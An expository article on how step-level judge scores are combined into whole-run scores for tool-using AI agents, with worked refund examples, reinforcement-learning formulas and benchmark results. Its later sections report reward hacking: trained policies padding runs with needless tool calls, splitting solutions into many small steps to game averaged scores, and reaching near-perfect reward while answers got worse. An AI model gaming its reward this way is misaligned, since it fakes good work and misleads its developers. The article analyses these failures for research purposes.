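# Combining step-level judgments into trajectory-level preferences for tool-using AI agents

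## Judging an agent's actions and judging its whole run

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can operate other software, such as a search engine, a command line or a company's order database. It works on a task by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call, until it gives an answer or stops. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) can grade each action. But developers who train agents, or who pick the best of several attempts at a task, usually need a judgment of the whole attempt, or at least of which attempt was better. So they have to combine the grades, and they can use any of several simple formulas. These formulas often rank different attempts first, and an agent learns different habits depending on which one is used.

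### Steps, runs and judges

A step is one action of the agent, usually a tool call, together with the reasoning before it and the result the tool returns. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) define a step the same way in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, for agents that analyse data by writing code. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of steps from the task to the final answer or state. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SeekJudge* that runs have grown from tens of steps to hundreds for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.

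In τ-bench, a common test of customer service agents, the agent talks to a simulated customer and works on the database of a shop or an airline. *CAST* (2026) counts 15 tools for the shop, seven that change records and eight that don't. A wrong cancellation does damage, while a needless lookup only wastes a little time. The shop's instructions therefore require the agent to say what it is about to do and get an explicit yes from the customer before any cancellation, change, return or exchange. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints these instructions.

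The simplest way to judge a run is to look only at how it ended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome. If an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, that message is part of the record, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) defines success by the outcome, with a reward of 1 if the final database matches a target and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on the end of the run is called an outcome reward.

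An outcome reward gives every successful run a 1, however clumsy the run was. Wan and colleagues argue that no fixed rule can check the result of an open-ended instruction, such as drawing a picture. Even where a fixed rule does apply, it can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test checked for.

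Judgments of single steps supply some of this missing information. Human experts are the most careful judges. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Human labelling is too slow and expensive for training, where a policy may produce many thousands of runs, so developers mostly use a process reward model (PRM), which is a model trained or prompted to score steps. The best of the 20 language models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps.

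That figure overstates how well judges spot errors, since most steps in most runs are fine and a judge can raise its score by approving them. On computer-use runs, Wan and colleagues scored judges on the bad steps alone. Their strongest version found 43% of the steps that humans had marked as errors, and slightly under half of the steps it flagged were errors. Step scores are therefore noisy, especially for the bad steps, which matter most. Depending on the PRM, a score may represent the chance that the current step is correct or the chance that the run will still succeed from there.

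### From step scores to a run score

Failed runs can contain many correct steps, and successful runs can contain wrong ones. In the collection of Fan and colleagues, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs on BFCL, a test of tool calling, were correct, as were 47.3% of the steps in failed customer-service runs. On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the lowest success rate of the five models that produced the runs, but still had a fairly high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

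So someone has to choose how the step scores add up to a judgment of the run. Write r₁, r₂, …, r_T for the scores of a run with T steps. An aggregation rule is a function A that turns them into one number, the run score R:

R = A(r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

Six rules cover most of what people use:

- Sum: R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T
- Mean: R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T
- Minimum: R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_T)
- Product: R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T
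- Geometric mean: R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)
- Last score: R = r_T

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Anthropic applies the same arithmetic to repeated attempts, where an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Many implementations, including *MM-PRM* (2025), add the logarithms of the scores instead of multiplying the scores, which ranks runs in the same order. The geometric mean adjusts the product for the number of steps. Using only the last score discards the earlier ones, which makes sense for a PRM whose final score already takes the earlier steps into account, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues.

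In mathematics, the choice of rule for combining step scores sometimes makes very little difference in practice. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared rules on fixed sets of 32 candidate solutions per problem, using the same PRM scores each time. On 500 competition problems, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions 216 times, yet the selected answers were right 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. Different derivations often reach the same answer, so selecting a different solution often leaves the answer unchanged.

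Mistakes matter more in tool use because the steps themselves have effects, but the evidence on tool use is thin. Fan and colleagues selected the best of eight runs on GAIA, a set of research questions that need web tools, by either the number or the share of good steps, which are the sum and the mean when a judge scores each step 1 or 0. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, selecting by number gave 37.7% correct answers and selecting by share gave 45.3%. All of their percentages are multiples of 1/53, so the gap is probably four questions. The share did better than the number with all five judges, which is somewhat more persuasive than any one gap.

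### Three ways to handle a refund

An invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. A customer has returned a jacket and wants a refund. The agent attempts the task three times, and a judge scores each step between 0 and 1.

- Run A has four steps, with scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.95.
- Run B has three steps, each with a score of 0.75. The agent does the job in a slightly careless way, for example with a vague explanation to the customer.
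- Run C has eight steps, each with a score of 0.70. The agent looks up the same order again and again before it pays.

Runs B and C both end with the money in the right account.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.15 | 2.25 | 5.60 | C |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.06 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 | B |
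| Last score | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |

Each of the three runs wins under at least one rule. Run C wins under the sum simply because it is long, and its length also puts it far behind under the product. Run A's ranking depends almost entirely on how much weight the rule gives to one bad step.

We can't tell from the scores whether that step should count for much, because 0.30 could describe two quite different events. Suppose first that in step 3 the agent sends the refund to the wrong account and the money can't be recovered, and in step 4 it writes the customer a clear and polite confirmation. Fan and colleagues single out this kind of irreversible side effect as the main difference between tool use and mathematics, where a solver can usually go back and fix an error. Run A should then rank last, below even the plodding run C, and only the minimum of the six rules ranks it there.

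Suppose instead that in step 3 the agent mistypes the order number in a search and gets nothing back, then in step 4 uses the correct number and pays the refund. The mistake delays the run by only a second or two. Run A is now a good run, probably the best of the three, but ranking by minimum step score still puts it last. The four scores are identical in both cases, so no function of those scores alone can judge the run correctly in both.

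The missing information could be added in two obvious places, one of which is the step score. Qiu and colleagues trained their judge to give 0.5 to an error that the agent can still correct and 0 to one from which it cannot recover, which would distinguish the typo from the lost money. This does not fix every rule for combining scores, since a run with scores 1, 1, 0 and 1 still has a mean of 0.75, the same as run B. Fan and colleagues also have the judge mark down every later step that depends on an error until the agent corrects it, so the polite confirmation in the first story would lose its high score.

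The outcome can also be included in the run score. For training, Qiu and colleagues give half the weight to the outcome and half to the mean step score. On the refund runs, this gives B 0.88 and C 0.85. Run A gets 0.39 if the money went astray and 0.89 if it did not, so the runs are ranked correctly in both cases. Qiu and colleagues also overwrite the last step's score when it contradicts the outcome, which would put B slightly ahead of A when the money did not go astray. This method requires a reliable way to check where the money went.

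### What developers do with a run score

The most direct use is best-of-N, which has the unchanged agent produce N runs of the same task and keeps the one with the highest run score. If the agent's tools change real records, the runs have to take place in a copy of the environment, since otherwise the discarded runs would have paid refunds too. More candidates help only if the scores are good, because with a flawed judge they mainly add chances to pick a bad run that happens to score well. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, Qiu and colleagues found that going from 8 to 16 candidates raised the success rate from 39.8% to 40.9% with their own PRM, but lowered it from 31.3% to 29.1% with a much larger PRM built for mathematics.

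A run score can also express a preference between two runs. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, which gives the probability that run i beats run j as

P(i beats j) = σ(R_i − R_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Stretching the scale, however, changes the probability. When the run score is the mean, A beats C with a probability of 52%, but when it is the sum, C beats A with a probability of 92%. The second preference looks far more certain merely because sums are bigger numbers. Developers normally use the model in the other direction, fitting scores that predict people's choices between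 pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

The third use is reinforcement learning, where the policy produces runs and training makes the actions in the better ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), fast becoming the standard method for agents. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each run gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

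advantage of run i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a run's actions more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The three refund runs, treated as one group, have the following advantages.

| Run score used as reward | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.36 | −1.00 | +1.37 |
| Mean | +1.16 | +0.12 | −1.28 |
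| Minimum | −1.41 | +0.83 | +0.58 |

With the sum, the policy learns to repeat lookups as run C does, while with the mean it learns to avoid repeating them. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how close the runs were. Under the mean, A and C differ by less than 0.09, but their advantages are as far apart as if one run had been excellent and the other terrible. Lambert discusses this side effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Groups with little variation get larger advantages than their differences deserve, but dropping the division would weaken the signal from hard tasks where only one or two attempts succeed. If all runs in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

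In its basic form, GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains a model to decide when a question needs clarifying, openly accepts that if a run contains one useful question to the user and one redundant one, training reinforces or discourages both equally. Credit can be divided more finely, but without that, all four steps of run A in the refund example receive the run's advantage under the mean, +1.16. If step 3 was the transfer to the wrong account, training makes that transfer more likely next time.

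## What a step score measures

In the refund example, the third step of run A scored 0.30 both when the agent lost the money and when it only mistyped an order number. Equal scores can be reasonable if the judge grades only whether a step was right, because both steps were wrong. A judge that estimates how likely the customer is to get the refund would score them very differently.

Most step scores measure one of four things: the probability that the step is correct, the chance that the run will succeed from this point, the progress that the step made, or how well the step meets a set of written criteria. The table shows roughly how an ideal judge of each kind would score the two versions of run A, assuming the agent had a 70% chance of success before its first step. The bottom row uses Fan and colleagues' scoring rules.

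| What the score measures | Money lost in step 3 | Typo in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of each step on its own | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Chance of success from here | 0.80, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.88, 1 |
| Progress | +0.10, +0.10, −0.90, 0 | +0.10, +0.10, −0.02, +0.12 |
| Marks (+1, 0 or −1) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, +1 |

The last chance-of-success score alone is enough to distinguish the two versions completely, whereas correctness scores do not distinguish them at all.

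### Correctness

The most direct way to get correctness scores is to have people mark steps and then train a model to predict the marks. PRM800K, the best-known collection of such marks, holds human labels for about 800,000 steps of mathematics solutions. Many developers use a strong language model to produce the labels instead. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to biology. The labelling model was given the right answer and marked each step of a solution as good, acceptable or bad. The paper then converted good and acceptable labels to 1 and bad labels to −1, and discarded every step after the first bad one.

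Zeng and colleagues then checked 90 of these solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution was free of errors and with 70% of the verdicts that it contained one. When they removed the right answer and the definitions of the marks from the prompt, agreement on the solutions judged error-free fell from 83% to 7%, apparently because the model found errors almost everywhere. The same problem could affect agents, since a judge that watches a live agent has no right answer to look at.

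Discarding the steps after an error also changes what the score means. The PRM then trains only on steps whose predecessors were all correct, so it learns the probability that a step is correct *given that every earlier step was correct*. It still outputs scores for steps after a first error, but its training doesn't determine what those scores should be.

### Chance of success

Developers can also get labels without anyone reading the steps. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often the final answer is right. Researchers call the continuations rollouts and the method Monte Carlo estimation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* used eight rollouts per step. A soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, so five out of eight gives 0.625. A hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches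 the right answer and 0 if none does.

Both labels depend heavily on the model that completes the rollouts. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it in 20% of rollouts. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step will usually get a hard label of 1. Correct steps can also be mislabeled when the problem is difficult. If the model finds the answer only 10% of the time even after a correct step, the chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0 is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

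*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes what looks like an example of this. The problem asks for the radius of a circle whose area divided by its circumference is 20. Step 3 of the solution is the correct equation πr²/(2πr) = 20, but its label is "false". Step 4 then omits the 2 from the denominator. Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, a large public collection of rollout labels, so probably every rollout from step 3 reached a wrong answer.

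Such labels make for poor error detection. ProcessBench is a test in which a judge must find the first wrong step of a mathematics solution, or declare the solution free of errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* trained PRMs on different labels and compared them on it:

- 860,000 solutions with rollout labels gave a score of 40.1 out of 100.
- The same solutions with labels from a language model gave 46.5.
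- 264,000 solutions with human labels gave 56.5.

On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, the PRM with rollout labels accepted only 54% of the error-free solutions, against 86% for the PRM with human labels. One would expect this gap if many correct steps in hard problems had received a 0.

The order reversed when the same PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions. Training on rollout labels gave 65.9% right answers, compared with 65.3% for the language model's labels and 64.9% for human labels. The differences are small, but their direction makes sense because best-of-N counts only final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Correctly marking down such a solution can lower a PRM's best-of-N score. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the faulty step in about 4% of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K found it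 in 38%.

The paper addressed this by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a language model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

Rollouts also pose a practical problem for agents. Failed customer-service runs in Fan and colleagues' collection average 15.8 steps, so labeling one with eight rollouts per step would take about 126 partial runs. Each rollout has to start from an exact copy of the database and the conversation as they stood after the step being scored. A developer can make these copies in a simulated shop, but often can't on the open web.

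### Progress and marks

If V_t is the chance of success after step t, the progress made by that step is

p_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

Rewards of this type appeared in work on mathematics in 2024. They are attractive for agents because a needless lookup scores about zero, even if it is correct. Progress scores can also be summed safely, because the intermediate estimates cancel. However, they are noisy. When the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Most single steps probably change the chance of success by less than that, so a developer who wants reliable progress labels needs many more rollouts or a model that smooths the estimates across many similar steps.

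A rubric score follows written criteria, set in advance, for what deserves each number, as in the three-point scales of Fan and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues. A rubric can include things that the other scores miss, such as whether the agent asked for permission. But the numbers are partly arbitrary. Nobody has measured, for instance, whether an error that earns 0.5 on Qiu and colleagues' scale is half as bad as one that earns 0.

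Labelling quality again depends on who applies the rubric. Qiu and colleagues had a language model assign the marks. Human experts had first checked its explanations for common types of error and turned them into examples for the prompt. In 100 spot checks, 86% of the marks were right.

### Which rule fits which score

For correctness scores, the product can be the chance that every step is right even when errors are not independent. Write C_t for the event that step t is correct. By the chain rule of probability,

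P(all steps correct) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(C_T | C₁, …, C_(T−1))

For the product of the step scores to equal the probability that every step is right, each score only has to be conditional on the earlier steps being right. A process reward model (PRM) estimates roughly these conditional probabilities if its training data stop at the first error. Using the minimum score has a looser justification. No score exceeds 1, so the product can't be larger than the smallest score.

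The same multiplication makes no sense for chances of success, because each of these already takes the rest of the run into account. Compare two solutions:

- The first has four steps, with success estimates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. It started on a difficult problem and ended with an answer that is certainly right.
- The second has two steps, with estimates of 0.5 and 0.5. Its answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

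The second solution ranks higher by the product of its step scores, 0.25 to 0.19, and by the minimum, 0.5 to 0.4. Both methods lower the first solution's ranking because its success was in doubt at an earlier step. The last score puts the first solution ahead, 1.0 to 0.5, which is the ranking anyone choosing between finished solutions wants. But the last score evaluates the outcome, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* notes that a PRM used in this way no longer does what PRMs were meant to do.

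When step scores measure correctness, the last score is in principle a bad choice for scoring the whole trajectory. In the version of run A where the money is lost, step 4 is a polite message to the customer, and a judge that checks only whether the message is well written can give it full marks.

Multiplying the rubric marks of Fan and colleagues would give meaningless scores, since two errors make (−1) × (−1) = +1 and a single neutral step makes the whole run's score zero. The minimum is safer because it uses only the order of the marks. Replacing −1, 0 and +1 with 0, 0.5 and 1 never changes which of two runs has the higher minimum. It can change which has the higher sum when the runs differ in length, because each neutral step now adds 0.5 instead of 0.

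### The evidence from mathematics

Experiments only partly support this matching of rule and score. They all concern mathematics or closely related questions, and all use best-of-N or voting rather than training.

Rating a whole trajectory by its last step's score first worked well in 2024, with a PRM built on Google's PaLM 2 and trained on soft labels from 16 rollouts per step. The last score beat both the minimum and the product of the step scores. Earlier work had favoured the minimum, probably because it used different labels. Used this way, the PRM in effect judges outcomes, but it still picked better answers than a model trained only on outcomes. Step labels may therefore help a model learn to judge even when only its last score is used.

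*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the minimum step score for best-of-N and the product of step scores for weighted voting, which adds up the run scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total. This makes sense in theory, because best-of-N needs only a ranking, while weighted voting adds scores and so works best when they resemble probabilities.

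Sun and colleagues also trained a model on both step labels and outcome labels to predict whether each step and, at the end, the whole solution was correct. When the step labels came from people, this model did better than both a pure PRM and a pure outcome model. With Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, the extra outcome data did not help significantly, plausibly because those labels already contain information about the outcome.

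The most detailed comparison is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. It reports that the last score did significantly better than the product and the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and that the opposite held for PRMs trained on labels from people or language models. The paper's results for various published PRMs fit this pattern much less closely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each PRM picks the best of eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter solver, averaged over seven test sets.

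| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and language model agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

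The last score performs best for only one of the four PRMs with rollout labels, largely because of one test set, MMLU STEM, which consists of multiple-choice questions. The last score does badly there with every PRM in the table, perhaps because the last step often does little more than give the letter of the chosen answer. Without MMLU STEM, the last score performs best for three of the four PRMs with rollout labels and for neither of the other two, which is much closer to the paper's claim. But with solutions from a larger solver, it performs best for only two of the four, even without MMLU STEM. The theory is probably right, but the effect is small enough that the choice of test questions can hide it.

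The differences are also small because the rules often return the same score. For four of the published PRMs, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, and in those solutions the minimum and the last score are identical.

Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for combining step scores over 54 combinations of solver, base model, training objective and test set. The mean gave 47.45% correct answers, the minimum 47.34%, the product 47.01% and the maximum 45.88%. They didn't test the last score, although their labels came from rollouts. Their PRM reads each solution forwards and backwards and mixes the two scores for each step, so an early score can reflect a later mistake, and the last score is less distinctive than in an ordinary PRM.

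The mean and the minimum differ by only 0.11 points, which is too little to show that either is better. Zhang and colleagues kept the minimum, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof. More surprisingly, using the maximum, which ignores every step except the best one, lowered performance by less than two points. This suggests that the scores of steps in the same solution rise and fall together, so the choice of rule makes little difference.

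### Why an agent's steps are harder to score

A step in a mathematics solution is text, and a careful reader can check it against the text before it. An agent's step also changes something outside the text or retrieves information from outside it. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that had to draw a map with a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone around some proposed roads. The code ran and the program reported that it had saved the image, but the buffer was missing. A process reward model (PRM) that read only the code and the message marked the step as correct.

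Qiu and colleagues therefore let their judge run code and inspect files before it gives a score. When choosing the best of 16 runs on DABStep's data-analysis tasks, a judge that only reasoned about the text reached 38.9%. One that could run code over several turns reached 39.8%, and adding the mark for correctable errors raised that to 40.9%. Each gain is four or five of the 450 tasks, so an improvement is plausible but its size is uncertain.

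Exploration causes the opposite mistake. An agent that opens an unfamiliar data file may guess the name of a column, get an error message, and then look up the real name. The guess is wrong as a piece of reasoning, but it takes little effort and gives the agent useful information. Qiu and colleagues collected such steps from runs that ended with the right answer, and found that general-purpose PRMs often scored them as if they were fatal errors.

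Whether a tool call is right can also depend on facts that the call doesn't contain. In τ-bench, the same call to cancel an order is correct after the customer has said yes but a violation before then. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated file system. A user wants some files copied into a backup folder, and the agent issues a copy command with full file paths. The plan is fine, but this tool only copies within the current folder, so the agent should have changed folders first. A judge has to know the tool's rules and track which folder the agent is in.

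Steps that follow an error, such as the polite message after the lost refund, can still be worth labelling, because an agent may notice the error and repair it, or do a separate part of the task well. In mathematics, labellers can drop everything after the first error because the proof has already failed. A developer who does the same with an agent's steps loses the labels that would train a judge to recognise a recovery.

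### How AgentProcessBench labels steps

Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench with these difficulties in mind. They took 50 tasks from each of four tests, which cover search, web research, tool calling and customer service, and had five models attempt every task. A useful step earns +1, including one that spots and fixes an earlier mistake. Trying a valid web address that returns an error gets 0. False statements, invented evidence and broken rules get −1, as does repeating a failed action without a real change of approach. Model judges are also instructed to rate a step by what the agent could have known at the time, whereas a rollout label depends on what happens afterwards.

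Under the rule that an uncorrected error also makes the later steps that depend on it bad, the share of good steps depends mostly on how early the run went wrong. For example, a ten-step run might have one error that the agent never corrects and on which all later steps depend. The run has two good steps if the error is in step 3 and eight if it is in step 9. Without the rule, it would have nine in either case.

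The rule also makes the judge's own mistakes more harmful, because one false alarm early on can lower the marks for the rest of a good run. Fan and colleagues tested this on the 53 GAIA questions. A judge first kept the runs it expected to succeed, then chose among them by their step marks. Without the rule, correct answers fell from 34 to 27 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 31 to 28 with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, but rose from 26 to 28 with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the rule only helps a judge that can follow an error through a run.

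The human labels look fairly reliable. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 (Cohen's kappa). However, the experts had seen labels from three language models while they worked. To check whether this had influenced them, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, and the new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps.

Model judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they tended to call correct. They were also much better at grading single steps than at finding where a run first went wrong. The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, graded 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or its absence, in 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, accuracy on the first error fell by a further 11 to 22 points, depending on the model. This weakness affects the minimum and the product most, because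 they rely on judges noticing a few bad steps.

### How ToolPRMBench labels steps

In ToolPRMBench, Li and colleagues have the judge choose the better of two actions instead of giving absolute marks. Each of the nearly 1,000 cases contains the history of a run up to some point, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. They collected the wrong actions in two ways. For some tasks, they followed a known good run, asked a model for its own next action at each step, and kept that action if it differed in substance from the good one. For others, they had a model attempt the whole task, took the failed runs, and had a language model find the first wrong step and write a correction.

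This design has no neutral category. An exploratory action can only appear as the better or the worse of two options, and an unusual but harmless action could be marked as the "wrong" one simply because it departs from the known good run. Li and colleagues tried to catch such cases by having three language models vote on every pair, and in a sample of 100 the results agreed with human judgment 96% of the time. Steps after the first error get no label, so the benchmark tests whether a judge can spot the first mistake in a run, but not how it would score a run that is already off course.

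A judge that guesses would be right half the time. PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing did about as well as guessing, scoring between 49% and 53%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 75.1% and GPT-5 74.4%. Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on cases of the same kind, and it had the highest score, 78.6%.

That lead comes entirely from one of the four parts of the benchmark. On the cases from BFCL, the trained model got 86% right, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 44% and 46%, which is worse than guessing, even though both had voted on the labels. Perhaps these cases depend on quirks of tools like the copy command, which a model learns only by training on them, or the labels may follow a convention the trained model learned. On the two parts that supplied none of its training data, the trained model scored 85% and 73%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92% and 93%.

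Accuracy on these pairs seems to carry over to selecting whole runs. Li and colleagues used various models to guide a best-of-8 search on two of the underlying tests, and the models that did better on ToolPRMBench brought larger gains. Judges with accuracy below 50% often made the agent's results worse than having no judge.

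## Adding or averaging step scores

Qiu and colleagues describe adding and averaging as the typical ways to combine step scores. Under both rules, good steps make up for bad ones. Even if a judge marks down a serious error, the run can still outscore another because its other steps went smoothly. A policy trained on these run scores can therefore raise its reward either by making fewer mistakes or by adding high-scoring steps around them.

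### Padding and dilution

An extra step raises the sum if its score is above zero, and it raises the mean if its score is above the run's current mean. Most PRMs give scores between 0 and 1, so almost any extra step raises the sum, even one with a low score. In the refund example, one needless lookup with a score of 0.95 would more than offset what run A lost through its bad step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a repeated bonus for each step can even reward an agent for delaying the end of the task.

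Agents can make too many calls even when the extra ones add no reward. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools. The reward was the share of the calls in a reference solution that the model also made, so extra calls did not affect it. After 100 training updates, the model made 18.3 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed only 3.2 on average. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it reached its call limit without giving an answer. Summing positive step scores would have rewarded those extra calls. In the mathematics experiments behind PURE, a method that uses the minimum step reward, training collapsed when step rewards were summed instead.

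The mean doesn't reward length as such, since eight steps at 0.70 average the same as three. But easy steps dilute a bad one. Run A has three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.30. If the agent adds further steps that score 0.95, until the run has T steps in all, the mean is

R = 0.95 − 0.65 / T

The average over the original four steps is 0.79. Adding six steps raises it to 0.885, although the flaw is still there. In a run of 100 steps, the flaw lowers the average by less than 0.01. If the bad step was the transfer to the wrong account, a long-running agent could lose the customer's money with almost no drop in its reward.

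The mean also discourages steps that are necessary but difficult. If a run has averaged 0.80 so far and the judge will score the next necessary step at 0.70, taking that step lowers the run score. Stopping or doing something easier looks better, unless another part of the reward depends on finishing the task.

A policy may also be able to change what counts as a step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that policies solving mathematics problems gamed averaged step scores by splitting their solutions into many small steps or merging everything into one. Suppose one of a solution's four steps is wrong. The share of correct steps is 75%, but it rises to 12 out of 13, or 92%, if the policy splits each correct step into four. A tool-using agent has less freedom to do this because its tool calls mark the steps, but it could still read a file in ten pieces instead of one,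 or put a whole task into a single script.

### What averaging does well

The case for the mean is that step scores are noisy. Suppose the judge's error on each step has a standard deviation of σ and the errors are independent. The error of the mean then has a standard deviation of

σ / √T

With σ = 0.2, this is 0.10 for a run of four steps and 0.05 for a run of 16. The mean also limits the effect of a single false alarm. If a judge gives nine good steps 0.95 and wrongly gives the tenth 0.10, the mean is still 0.865, while the minimum is 0.10 and the product is 0.06.

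However, the effect of a single real flaw shrinks as 1/T, faster than the noise does. The table shows this for a flaw that lowers one step's score by 0.65, again with σ = 0.2.

| Steps in the run | Effect of one flaw on the mean | Noise in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.020 |

From 11 steps on, the noise is larger than the effect of the flaw. By contrast, if one agent is worse by 0.05 at every step, the gap in the mean stays at 0.05 however long the run is, and it becomes easier to detect as the noise falls. Averaging therefore detects general sloppiness well but is bad at detecting one disastrous action.

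The square-root rule also depends on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. A judge that misunderstands the task, or that likes tidy-looking output, will make similar errors at many steps. If the errors at any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ² / T + (1 − 1/T) ρσ²

The second term doesn't vanish in long runs. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation never falls below 0.10, no matter how many steps the judge scores.

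In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a good example of scores that suit averaging. They trained a PRM with 0.6 billion parameters without separate labels for individual steps. Instead, they labeled every step "right" if the solution's answer was right and "wrong" if it was wrong. Many of these labels are false, so the PRM could also assign part of its probability to a third, neutral class for doubtful cases. Each step score is in effect a rough estimate of whether the whole solution is right, and the mean pools these estimates.

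On six sets of competition problems, with 32 candidate solutions per problem, this method chose a correct answer for 137 of 260 problems. Taking the most common answer was correct for 124, and the best of seven larger reward models was correct for 127. Yu and colleagues didn't try other aggregation rules, so part of the gain may come from the PRM's design, which takes the solver's internal states as input instead of its text.

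### Training on the mean

When a rule is used only to select from a fixed set of runs, it is exposed only to the padding already in them, but in training the policy can learn to produce more. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of this in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, as part of their work on PROSE, a method that trains a language model on multiple-choice medical questions without using the right answers. A medical PRM estimates the probability that each reasoning step is correct, the run score serves as the reward, and GRPO updates the policy. If a program can't find a valid answer at the end, the reward is zero.

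To compare the rules, they trained on MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions, once with the minimum step score as the reward and once with the mean. They kept the PRM, the policy and the training set-up the same.

| Rule | Change in accuracy from the untrained model | Reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | +8.5 points | about 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Mean | −0.9 points | close to 1.0 |

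When the reward was the mean of the step scores, the policy reached an almost perfect reward but gave slightly worse answers than before training, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

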